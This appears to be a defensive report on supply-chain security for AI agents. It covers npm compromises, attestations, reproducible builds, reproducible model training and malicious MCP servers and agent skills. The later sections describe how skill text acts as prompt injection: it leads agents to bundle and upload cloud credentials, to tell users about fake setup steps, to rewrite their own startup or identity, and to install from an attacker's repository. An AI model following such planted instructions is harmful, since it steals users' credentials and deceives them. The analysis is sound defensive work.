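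The project also concedes that a check of the expected builder would have passed, and that no policy on the attestation can repair the damage once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow. SLSA recommends that consumers also require attestations about the source code, but those would presumably have passed too, since TanStack's official source was clean.

GitHub marked both release jobs as failed, although packages had appeared on npm while they ran. SLSA says that monitoring for this combination, which is visible outside the attestation, would have revealed the attack within minutes, but that standard provenance tools don't check whether a job succeeded.

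That signal would have come slightly too late to block the uploads. In TanStack's timeline, the first packages reached npm at 19:20:39 and the first job ended at 19:20:47. The second set arrived six seconds before its job ended. Checking the job's status at upload would have shown it still running, so a registry would have had to hold the packages until the job finished.

Detection was also a matter of luck. TanStack admits that the attackers' code happened to break the tests, and that more careful attackers could have published unnoticed for hours longer. GitHub would then have marked the jobs as successful, so monitoring for failed jobs would have found nothing.

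The critics are therefore right that a valid attestation is weak evidence that a package is safe. But the axios attack is a good reason to keep the check, because the missing attestation was visible as soon as the package was published.

### An agent that trusts any valid attestation

Suppose an agent's harness requires a valid attestation from the expected repository and workflow. At 01:00 on 31 March, the agent requests axios and the registry returns 1.14.1. The harness rejects it because it has no attestation, and can fall back on 1.14.0, which passes. This works only if the harness blocks packages without an attestation rather than just warning about them.

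At 19:30 on 11 May, the same agent requests a TanStack package. The harness confirms the signature, digest, builder, repository and parameters, but the worm still runs during installation. It steals any credentials in the agent's environment, and if those credentials allow publishing to npm, it spreads to more packages.

A lock file from before the attack would have protected the agent, since the last good version of most affected packages dated from 15 March, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). A one-day waiting period would probably have worked too, because an outside researcher publicly reported the malware at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. Removal took longer. npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack could only deprecate most of the versions and wait for npm to take them down. Deprecation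 adds a warning to an installation but doesn't stop it, so it gives little protection to an unsupervised agent.

The worst harness design would skip the waiting period or the malware scan for packages that have an attestation. On 11 May, a harness built that way would have skipped the checks that could have caught the worm.

### What TanStack, GitHub and npm changed

TanStack deleted all its caches on the evening of the attack, rebuilt the faulty workflow and pinned third-party actions to exact commits. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack later removed the `pull_request_target` trigger from its build system, switched off caching and stopped using text messages for two-factor authentication. It also planned to require a check of every proposed change with zizmor, a program that looks for security mistakes in GitHub workflows. Axios also added zizmor, according to its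 changelog on UNPKG.

GitHub, which also owns npm, changed the defaults that had made the first two weaknesses possible. In June, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its checkout action, the standard step for fetching source code. The new version refuses to fetch a fork's proposed code into a privileged workflow of this kind. In July it planned to extend the refusal to older versions, though workflows pinned to an exact version would not receive it automatically. TanStack's size check was pinned to version 6.0.2, so it would have missed the fix until somebody updated it. Projects can opt out, and the change doesn't cover code that a workflow fetches by other means.

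The cache change is more fundamental. Under GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a workflow that an outsider can start can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This would have stopped the TanStack attack at its middle step, even with the faulty size check. It doesn't bring GitHub's ordinary builds up to level 3, because trusted workflows can still write to a cache that other workflows use.

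npm added a human decision before publication. With staged publishing, which GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced on 22 May, a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A project can restrict its release workflow to the queue. TanStack's postmortem had complained that trusted publishing involved no review of individual releases, so that any code in the workflow could publish. With staging, 84 unexpected versions would have been waiting for a maintainer to approve them. It might have done less for axios, where the attackers controlled a maintainer's computer and two-factor authentication had already failed to stop them.

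In September, npm made staging the default for trusted publishing and began withholding the approval button until a malware scan is complete. It also now lets a package have several trusted workflows (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). When only one was allowed, some maintainers kept a long-lived token for releases that workflow couldn't handle, which may be why axios still had a token for its 0.x line.

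The change that helps agents most directly is that npm version 12 no longer runs a dependency's installation scripts unless the project has approved them, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains. Both attacks relied on such scripts. The TanStack packages also started theirs through a dependency fetched from GitHub rather than npm, and version 12 blocks such dependencies by default. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that version 12 became available on 8 July. The release also begins to phase out publishing tokens that bypass two-factor authentication.

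These defaults protect an agent without it having to check anything, as long as its environment has the new version. But they only protect it during installation. Malicious code can also sit in the library itself and run when a program loads it, as it did in LiteLLM 1.82.7. Scripts are approved with an ordinary command, so the harness has to stop the agent from approving them itself when an installation fails.

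Each project still chooses whether to use staging. In late August, seven weeks after npm 12 came out, attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a code generator. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that all ten had valid provenance.

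## XZ Utils, SolarWinds and reproducible builds

A genuine attestation didn't reveal the malware inside TanStack's release job, but rebuilding a package elsewhere and comparing the files can expose that kind of tampering. In *Reproducible Builds*, Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) base trust in a file on agreement between several independent builders, so users don't have to rely on any one of them. The comparison is only useful if two untampered builds produce the same bytes, and by default they often don't.

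### Making a build repeat exactly

To reproduce a build, as Levsen (2026) defines it in the conference talk *reproduce.debian.net*, a rebuilder needs the same source code, build environment and build instructions. Whoever releases the software decides which features of the environment must match.

Suppose two people build version 2.4.1 of pdf-heron, the invented PDF converter, from the same commit. Nobody has tampered with anything, but the digests differ. These are typical causes:

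| What differs | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The build writes the current time into the file | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last source change |
| The file contains the path of the folder where the build ran | Build in the same path everywhere, or leave the path out |
| The build packs files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort them first |
| The two machines have different compilers or libraries | Record the exact versions and install those for the rebuild |

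Levsen says timestamps are by far the most common cause of differences between builds, followed by build paths. The Linux distribution Debian saves a `.buildinfo` file describing each build's environment, and a rebuilder uses the file to recreate that environment. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, describes two of its tools in a monthly report. One disturbs file system behaviour to expose builds that depend on it, and the other locates the differences between two files.

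A small difference in one file of a package can change another file too. A wheel, Python's ready-to-install package format, contains a list of its files' digests. If a newer build tool writes its version number into one file, the list also changes, as Dietrich and White (2026) explain in *No Snake Oil*, a study of rebuilds on PyPI.

### Three rebuilders and one converter

Now suppose three organisations, A, B and C, each rebuild the converter. The published file has the digest 7c1e…a94f, shortened here to 7c1e:

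| A | B | C | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e | The published file matches the source |
| 7c1e | 7c1e | e05b | C has a different environment or a compromised machine |
| 40d2 | 40d2 | 40d2 | The publisher's build added something, or it used other source code or tools |
| 40d2 | 91aa | e05b | The build isn't reproducible, so there is no evidence either way |

The third row is the most alarming, since random variation would not make three rebuilders agree with each other and disagree with the publisher. The mismatch can still be harmless if all three chose the wrong commit. Dietrich and White give an example from freezegun, a Python testing library. The rebuild tool Macaron took the source commit from the package's SLSA attestation, which named the commit that had started the release job. The next commit raised the version number, so Macaron built version 1.5.1 instead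 of 1.5.2. Macaron's developers have since fixed this.

The second row often has a harmless explanation too. In April 2026, the Arch Linux user tropicalia (2026), in *[SOLVED] Reproducible status*, listed several packages that the distribution's official rebuilder had marked as unreproducible but that seemed to match when rebuilt at home.

A client therefore needs a rule for disagreement. One answer comes from kpcyrd, the developer of the rebuilding program rebuilderd. kpcyrd's *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (2025) announced an experimental add-on for apt, Debian's installer, in which the user chooses N trusted rebuilders and requires at least X of them to confirm a package. An attacker who has tampered with the published file must then also get X rebuilders to confirm it falsely. An attacker who only wants to block an update must control

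N − X + 1

rebuilders. With two out of three, both attacks require two. If all three must agree, deception requires three but blocking requires only one, and every innocent failure blocks the package as well. If each rebuilder fails innocently 10% of the time, independently of the others, the unanimous rule refuses 27% of good packages and the two-out-of-three rule about 3%.

Real rebuilders are less independent than this. Levsen counts five or six for Debian, about five for Arch and one for Fedora, and all of them run rebuilderd, so a flaw in that program could mislead them all.

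### SolarWinds and a clean rebuild

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into SolarWinds' build system, where their malware swapped in an altered source file while Orion was compiling. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine key and sent it to thousands of customers in 2020 as an ordinary update. Customers who checked the digest and signature found nothing wrong, and anyone who reviewed the stored source code would have found no backdoor.

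A rebuild from that source on a clean machine would not have contained the backdoor, so its digest would have differed from the signed update's. Reproducible builds are best at exposing this kind of attack, which is listed in the third row of the table.

For the comparison to work, Orion's build would have had to be reproducible, because otherwise the backdoor would have been one difference among many harmless ones. Orion was proprietary, so volunteers could not rebuild it. SolarWinds would have had to run a second build itself or give the source to an outside firm, and compare the two builds before release. The second build would have had to run on machines that the attackers had not also reached.

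A customer can also avoid a compromised build system by installing the rebuilder's copy instead of the publisher's. According to SLSA, attacks specific to the original platform, such as a poisoned cache, don't affect a rebuilder with its own infrastructure. The customer then has to trust the rebuilder's build system.

### XZ Utils and the altered release archive

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that Linux distributions use for tasks such as unpacking source code. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that use it. Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, gives the fullest account of the attack on XZ Utils among the sources here, in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025).

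Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about three years making useful contributions to XZ Utils. Other identities, apparently the same person's, complained about slow maintenance until the main maintainer accepted help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins over ssh were taking half a second longer than usual on some Debian machines.

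Jia Tan had split the XZ backdoor between two places. The public repository contained the malicious machine code, disguised as compressed test files, but nothing there activated it. The instructions that extracted the code and built it into the XZ library were only in the release archives, which Jia Tan had made, signed and uploaded separately. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) explains that a change to the library's ordinary source code would have been obvious, so the attackers altered the code that generates the build scripts. Many distributions built XZ from the release archive. On Debian and Fedora, the ssh server loads the XZ library indirectly, and the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines.

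A signature could not have helped, because the attacker was the publisher. Ordinary rebuilding would have given false assurance. Malka later tested 17 snapshots of NixOS's package collection from 2017 to 2023 and found XZ reproducible in every one. Three rebuilders who started from the malicious archive in Debian's environment would therefore probably have produced the same backdoored library and confirmed it, as in the first row of the table. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) makes the same point about starting a reproducible build from a compromised archive.

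A reproducible build check can miss an attack if it rebuilds from the wrong source. In the SolarWinds attack, the source was clean and the build was compromised. In the XZ attack, the build correctly followed the instructions in the release archive, so the useful comparison was between the archive and the repository.

### Whether rebuilding could have exposed XZ

Malka considers it impractical as a general rule to compare the files in a release archive directly with those in the repository, because legitimate archives often differ from it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, defends adding finished manual pages and ready-made configuration scripts to archives because users then need fewer tools. A check that flagged every such archive would raise so many false alarms that it would soon stop being useful.

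The database project PostgreSQL avoids the problem by making its archive reproducible. Anyone can regenerate it from the repository and compare digests, and the digest of an archive like Jia Tan's would not match. But each project has to adopt the method, and a malicious maintainer has good reason not to.

Malka's own proposal requires no action from the maintainer. A distribution builds XZ twice, first from the release archive and then from the archive that GitHub automatically generates from the repository. If the maintainer's additions to the release archive are harmless, the two builds should produce identical libraries. NixOS can't use GitHub's archive for the first build because building XZ from it requires a tool that depends on XZ.

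The two libraries matched for a clean version, and matched again when Malka tested the backdoored version 5.6.1. The malicious script targeted Debian and Fedora and did nothing when it detected a different environment. The libraries differed only after Malka set a variable that the script looked for. The one from the release archive was then 258 KB instead of 210 KB and contained a function known from reports on the backdoor.

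So the test would not have detected the attack in XZ as NixOS actually built it. Malka admits this in a footnote, calling the title "a little bit catchy". The result was correct in a narrow sense, since NixOS's library did not contain the backdoor. For a distribution that the attackers targeted, the same double build should have revealed the backdoor, provided that everything else in the build was reproducible. It therefore makes sense to run the comparison in the environment of each distribution that ships the library.

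The attackers could have defeated the double build by also putting the altered instructions in the repository, but anyone following the project's changes might then have noticed them. Forcing an attacker to work in public helps, although a reviewer still has to spot the change.

Matching an archive to its repository also requires knowing which commit it came from. The July report from Reproducible Builds summarises VCAligner, a method from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that matches files by content instead of by version tags. Tags worked for 85% of 2,984 PyPI packages. For the other 15%, an auditor would have had to search 10.3 million commits, which VCAligner cut to under 65,000.

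Other defences apply during the build. *Build Code is Still Code* proposes isolating the phases of a build from one another in a sandbox, which would have kept the hidden code out of the XZ library. In *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (2025), Suozzo argues that backdoors like the one in XZ often cause unusual behaviour during builds, which monitoring can reveal. This is plausible, but the announcement includes no test on XZ itself.

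### How much software outsiders can reproduce

Debian has two services that test reproducibility, and they give different figures. One varies the build environment to look for weaknesses. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds listed 95.4% of packages in Debian's next release as reproducible under these conditions on ordinary PC processors. The other tries to recreate the files that Debian distributes, using the recorded build environment. Levsen reported 97.2% on this test in May for the same release and processor type. Gevers, of Debian's release team, says this second test is the one that matters to users, though some people call it "easy".

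In the same month, Debian began to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the next release won't accept new packages that rebuilders fail to reproduce, or updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older unreproducible packages may stay for now.

Coverage is lower elsewhere. Arch Linux's *Reproducible status* showed 86.3% of packages as reproducible in March 2025. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, checks reproducibility when it publishes an app. Reproducible Builds summarises a study that later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this check. The researchers could still build 83%, and 94% of those were identical to the originals, or about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures, so a build that is reproducible today may not be in a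 few years.

PyPI is far behind. Dietrich and White took 10,449 recent releases of popular packages, leaving out those with compiled components, and tried to rebuild each with Macaron and with Google's OSS Rebuild:

| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases rebuilt | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Identical to the file on PyPI | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Identical, as a share of all 10,449 | 10.5% | 10.8% |

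Macaron most often failed because it couldn't identify the source repository. Many of the differences between the rebuilt and published files were harmless, such as a different version number for the build tool. Dietrich and White therefore wrote a program, daleq4py, that removes known harmless differences before comparing the files. Among rebuilds whose Python source matched, it classified 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's as equivalent to the published files. These are about 34% and 42% of all the releases.

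This is a sensible compromise, but the user has to trust each rule about what to ignore. If a rule ignores too much, an attacker can hide code in the ignored part. Dietrich and White had to guard against packages that imitate the program's internal labels to make a malicious file look equivalent.

OSS Rebuild also removes known differences before it compares files. It then publishes a signed SLSA attestation for the original file, without any work by the publisher. If a package contains code that isn't in its public repository, it gets no attestation. In July 2025, Suozzo announced attestations for "thousands of packages" on npm, PyPI and Rust's registry, and in a 2026 talk he also mentioned Ruby packages and Debian. According to Google's *oss rebuild* page, the service covers only the most popular packages in each registry. Google gives no percentage for npm there, but npm has millions of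 packages, so thousands are a small part of it.

### Looking up a rebuild in the middle of a task

An agent that needs a PDF converter could in principle rebuild one to check it, but this takes time. Dietrich and White's experiment took about 24 days on one computer, or a little over three minutes per release for the two tools together. At half that time per package, a program with 80 packages would take more than two hours. Building is also risky, because a Python package can run its own code during the build. If an agent rebuilds a suspicious package on a machine that holds the user's passwords, it may expose them to malicious code, which is much of what the check was meant to prevent.

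Looking up someone else's rebuild result takes seconds. For a PyPI or npm package, the harness can fetch OSS Rebuild's attestation, check Google's signature and compare the digest with the downloaded file. For Debian packages, kpcyrd's add-on queries the chosen rebuilders whenever apt installs something, so the check doesn't depend on the model requesting it. People who prepare an agent's container can also check its packages before the agent runs. Levsen shows a Debian command that lists the unreproducible packages on a machine, 60 out of 2,268 in the example, and Arch Linux has a similar tool.

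It is hard to decide whether to load a package that has no rebuild result. The package may be too obscure or too new, or the rebuild may have failed for a harmless reason. LiteLLM suggests how common this could be. In Dietrich and White's experiment, OSS Rebuild could not rebuild version 1.83.13, which was released after the March attack, because it didn't support the project's build tool. A harness that required a confirmed rebuild would have blocked that genuine version.

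New releases are a problem even for packages that rebuilders cover. The malicious LiteLLM version on the FutureSearch laptop was six minutes old, too new to expect a published rebuild. A harness could install the newest version that a trusted rebuilder has confirmed. This would delay each release until it is confirmed, including urgent security fixes. In Levsen's figures, only 82.7% of the security updates for Debian's current stable release were reproducible on PC processors, compared with 95.6% of the main release. The number of security updates was small, but they are the packages users most need quickly.

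If Debian and PyPI both offer a suitable converter, an agent is much more likely to find a matching rebuild for Debian's. A matching rebuild would not protect the agent from another attack like the one on XZ, because Debian's rebuilders start from the source package that Debian distributes, and in 2024 that package contained Jia Tan's archive.

Lookups also reduce privacy. According to the documentation for *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, the chosen rebuilders can see which packages interest the user. An agent's sequence of requests could reveal a lot about its task, so a company might prefer to copy the published results in bulk and let its agents query the copy.

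### Why training is harder to repeat

Two training runs with the same data and recipe usually give slightly different weights. A rebuilder therefore usually can't verify a model by training it again and comparing digests, even though training, like a software build, is in principle a repeatable computation with known inputs.

Part of the reason is deliberate randomness. Training programs shuffle the data and start from random values, but developers can make both repeatable by saving the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Arithmetic is harder to control. Computers round after almost every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first,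 it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into thousands of parts, and different GPU models combine the parts in different orders. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each step starts from the rounded results of the one before.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that earlier researchers reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and replaying the random choices and adjusting the software. According to the guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training library, the right settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software version, but generally not across different processors or versions. An outside rebuilder would therefore need much the same hardware as the original developer.

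The company Gensyn removed this restriction for one small model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training anyone can check, step by step, on ordinary computers. The software adds numbers in the same order on every processor, rounds in the same way, and computes each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. It also orders the training data the same way regardless of the number of machines, so one computer can process the same examples as the original cluster.

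The original run took 29.5 days on 48 high-end GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues report that reproducible training was about five times slower than optimised ordinary training, but that figure excludes the time spent computing a digest of the model's state after every step. With the digests included, their measurements show that it was nearly seven times slower. To limit the slowdown, they used less precise arithmetic, and they trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, which scores better on benchmarks.

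An auditor can take one training step, replay it and compare the result with the published digest. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, too many for one ordinary computer, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Partial coverage gives weak protection against a careful attacker. If volunteers check a randomly chosen fraction f of the steps and the developer tampered with k of them, the chance that nobody notices is about

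(1 − f)ᵏ

If a tenth of the training steps are checked at random and five were tampered with, the chance of missing all five is 59%. Checking the later steps doesn't reveal the tampering, because each can continue correctly from a tampered state. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, so they reject less demanding methods that only show training was probably honest.

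They also call their arithmetic library proprietary. If outsiders can't inspect it, the auditors depend on the developer's software to check the developer's work, much as Debian's rebuilders all depend on rebuilderd.

A complete audit would check whether the published data and recipe produced these weights, so it would expose any training examples that the developer had left out of the published data. It would not show that the published data is harmless. If somebody had planted malicious examples in that data, every auditor would reproduce the resulting backdoor exactly, just as anyone rebuilding from the XZ archive would have reproduced its backdoor. An agent that downloads a model can't run such an audit during a task, and almost no models have a published audit that it could look up.

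## Agent tools and skills from malicious publishers

Someone who releases a new agent tool under their own account can publish it from the first day and controls its signing key and source repository, whereas Jia Tan had to contribute to XZ Utils before gaining the right to publish it. If the tool's publisher is malicious, a provenance check has no break-in or stolen credential to detect.

### postmark-mcp and the hidden recipient

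Postmark, which delivers email for other companies' software, had an MCP server on GitHub that let AI assistants send email, but says it had not published it on npm. On 15 September 2025, an npm user with no connection to the company uploaded a copy there under the name postmark-mcp. The early versions worked as advertised. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address linked to the publisher. Each email still reached its intended recipient and the tool reported success, so the agent received no sign of the extra copy.

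The npm package postmark-mcp was clean for only about two days before it turned malicious, though Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months first. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September.

Koi's rough estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is probably too high. It assumes that the package had 1,500 downloads a week and that a fifth of these came from organisations that actively used the tool. The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total. Many versions were released in two days, so some of these downloads were probably repeat or automated.

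The publisher didn't answer Koi's request for an explanation but deleted the package from npm. Snyk found it gone on 25 September. Deletion prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept forwarding email.

### Why the provenance checks would pass

Version 1.0.16 would pass every check described so far if the harness expected the publisher's own account and repository. The digest would match, because npm served the file that the publisher uploaded. The publisher's signature would verify, and a TUF repository would list the version as current. If the publisher had built the package on GitHub Actions, the build attestation would correctly name the publisher's repository and workflow. Anyone who rebuilt the package from that repository would get the same file, including the hidden recipient.

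The malicious postmark-mcp release would also pass checks that compare a release with earlier ones, because a single npm account published every version. The malicious axios release stood out because it came from a different identity than the one before. A three-day waiting period for postmark-mcp would have ended on 20 September, five days before Snyk found the package gone, and a seven-day wait would have ended one day before. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe until the next update.

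According to SLSA, its controls can't directly mitigate a malicious publisher, which is threat A on its list. An attestation records where a file came from, so it would be accurate even for a file that the attacker published.

### How many skills are malicious

In early 2026, attackers began publishing many more malicious skills, including on ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent framework OpenClaw. In February, anyone could publish there without a review or a signature (Bhardwaj, 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*). OpenSourceMalware found 28 malicious skills from 27–29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, and all of them used the same server to control the malware.

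Others tried to count the malicious skills in whole registries. Koi (2026) scanned ClawHub repeatedly as it grew. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) examined two registries that index skills on GitHub, and *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examined seven registries.

| Source and date | Skills examined | Malicious | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | Company's own scan |
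| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 (about 7.7%) | Continued scanning |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | Pattern search, test runs and manual review |
| Wang and colleagues, March | 150,108 | 400 (0.27%) | Joint analysis of text, settings and code, then manual review |

The highest share is about 75 times the lowest. Much of the gap probably comes from where and when each team looked, since Koi first scanned a small registry in the middle of a large attack. The teams also used different standards of proof. Liu and colleagues searched all the skills for 14 suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its behaviour. Two of the researchers reviewed the remaining 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

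That figure is best read as a minimum. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern never ran, and each container stopped after 60 seconds, so malware that waits longer would have gone unnoticed. Wang and colleagues' manual review confirmed only 400 of the 620 skills their program had flagged, so an unreviewed scan can contain many false alarms.

Other published figures measure different things. Snyk (2026) reported on 5 February that 36% of skills contained prompt injection, meaning text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Snyk also counted 1,467 malicious payloads, but one skill can contain several. Unit 42, a security research team, cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious.

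A few attackers account for most of these skills. Bhardwaj attributes 335 of Koi's first 341 to one campaign, ClawHavoc. Liu and colleagues trace 54.1% of their confirmed cases to one actor, who used templates to imitate well-known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) also found that most of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it analysed came from a few large campaigns. The share of malicious skills in a registry is a poor measure of an agent's risk, because one attacker can upload hundreds of skills that nobody installs, or push a handful to the top of the rankings.

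### Harm written in plain text

Wang and colleagues describe a malicious skill presented as a fix for remote access problems. Its instructions have the agent bundle diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle and gives an upload address, and a script sends the bundle there. Each file looks like part of ordinary troubleshooting, so a reviewer has to read all three together to notice the theft.

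A skill's text can do harm because an agent treats it as guidance for the task. According to *MalSkillBench*, attackers present harmful actions as routine steps, such as by calling password reading "authentication setup". Unit 42 points out that the attacker then needs no conventional software exploit, since the agent can already access the user's files, command line and stored credentials.

The text can also mislead the user through the agent. Trend Micro, another security company, found skills whose instructions led agents to tell users about a nonexistent setup step. A dialogue box then asked for the user's password. Asking users to approve each step gives little protection when they rely on the agent to explain what the step is for.

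Some malicious skills keep affecting an agent after the user stops using them. *MalSkillBench* describes one that changed the agent's startup configuration so every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code. Other skills rewrote the agent's description of its identity and goals. Removing the skill's folder might not undo these changes.

A digest or signature for a skill must cover every text file as well as the scripts. It still won't cover files the agent downloads by following instructions in the text, so the harness has to check those separately.

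### Cloned skills that turned malicious later

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a campaign in which an attacker copied two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use, and combined the copies with malicious text. The Paperclip copies spread through skills.sh, a public registry that Vercel runs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's whole repository into a GitHub organisation with a similar name |
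| 5 July | The copied skills, still clean, show their first installs on skills.sh |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide in seven places, and the skills appear on the registry's daily trending list |
| 13 and 20 July | The attacker publishes two malicious packages on PyPI |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories |

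The main skill files described legitimate tasks. The harmful instruction was in the setup guide, which the agent opened only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Skills are often split across files so that the agent loads only the text it needs, but someone who reads just the main file can miss the attack. Zenity Labs found the campaign by running skills in a test environment and observing them collect credentials.

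By then the install counters for the whole family of skills totalled more than 1.7 million. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports the figure in its headline as downloads, but nobody knows how many victims there were. The counters don't show unique users, many of the skills referred to one another, and some installs date from before 11 July, while the skills were still clean.

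Outside researchers found the first PyPI package in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the skills stayed malicious for about three weeks. One likely reason is that malware scanners for packages look mainly for harmful code, and the skill folders contained harmful instructions instead.

A user who had pinned the clean skill files by digest before 11 July would have kept them. But many skill loaders take whatever is on the main branch, and these would have fetched the new setup guide. A user who first pinned the skills after 11 July would have pinned the malicious files. The skills' popularity was also misleading, because skills.sh counted installs by skill name rather than by contents. If a registry counted installs separately for each digest, the count would restart whenever a publisher changed the files.

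The second PyPI package shows that a publisher's attestation can be accurate even when the package is malicious. Its public source code looked harmless, but its release workflow downloaded files that the attacker had uploaded by hand and published those instead. The upload used a short-lived identity token, as in trusted publishing. An attestation for it would correctly name the attacker's repository and workflow, even though the malware wasn't in the repository's source. Rebuilding the package from that source would have exposed the mismatch. The attacker could have avoided a mismatch by putting the malware in the source, as the publisher of postmark-mcp could have done with the hidden recipient.

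### What provenance can still do

Both attackers copied someone else's tool, and provenance is good at detecting copies. If a harness requires the official Postmark or Paperclip repository as the source, a copy fails the check. The harness must get the identity of the official repository from somewhere other than the copy. Postmark lists its official resources on its website and warns users against packages that aren't there. At the time of the attack, the list had no npm package, so a harness that followed it would have refused postmark-mcp.

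The Paperclip attacker tried to give agents a false expectation about where the software should come from. The setup guide called the attacker's repository the "only supported" source and told agents not to use the genuine npm package. An agent that looked for the official repository in the skill's own documentation would have found the attacker's instead.

Provenance also helps with recalls. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version of postmark-mcp. A company that records which versions its agents load can search those records to find the affected machines. Skills often have no meaningful version numbers, so the company can search for their digests instead. The seven copies of the Paperclip setup guide were identical, so one digest matches them all. It doesn't match edited copies, and Zenity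 Labs warns that copies of the instructions may survive in other repositories. If an agent ran in a temporary container, the company can search only what the harness recorded outside it.

Attribution is the weakest of these benefits. The npm account behind postmark-mcp had 31 other packages, and Snyk advised users to check whether they had any of them. But an account doesn't necessarily identify a person, and a new one is easy to create. The GitHub account behind the Paperclip copies had no public activity before 2 July, the day the attack began. Being identifiable may not deter an attacker either. Koi says that the publisher of postmark-mcp used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

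### What catalogues check before they sign

Another approach is for a catalogue to examine each skill and sign only those that pass. The agent then needs to trust the catalogue's judgement instead of every publisher's. The chip company NVIDIA does this for skills that teach agents to use its own products. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out the steps:

| Step | What NVIDIA checks |
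|---|---|
| Scan | Hidden instructions, risky behaviour, personal data and licence problems |
| Comparison with the catalogue | Whether another skill already does the same job |
| Live evaluation | Whether agents in a sandbox do better on a set of tasks with the skill than without it |
| Skill card | The skill's purpose, owner, dependencies and known risks |
| Signature | None: it lets users confirm that they have the version NVIDIA reviewed |

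The signature covers the whole folder, including the text, and by default verification fails if someone has added a file. If NVIDIA had signed the clean Paperclip skills on 5 July, the setup guide added on 11 July would have invalidated the signature. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

A signed skill can contain text that was never scanned, because the security scan skips certain folders that the signature covers, including the one with the evaluation tasks. Reviewers can also accept a high-risk finding if they record a reason.

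Users who follow the guide download NVIDIA's certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills, then use it to verify the signature. An attacker who takes over that repository could replace the certificate too, so a harness should store it beforehand, as it would a TUF root file. The harness should also run the verification itself, because NVIDIA describes verification as a separate step from installation.

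NVIDIA also avoids the hardest part of the problem, deciding whether to trust a skill from an unknown publisher, because it takes each skill in its catalogue from the team or source repository that owns the product. NVIDIA described the signing as an experiment when it announced the programme.

Open registries accept uploads from publishers they don't know, and their checks are generally lighter. Liu and colleagues found that neither of the two registries they studied vetted its skills. Wang and colleagues report that by March ClawHub was using its own scanner and VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many virus scanners. Bhardwaj cites an experiment in which VirusTotal missed most of a large set of malicious agent tools. Anthropic's official skill repository is curated and moderated, but Bhardwaj notes that nothing formally limits what its skills can do once they run.

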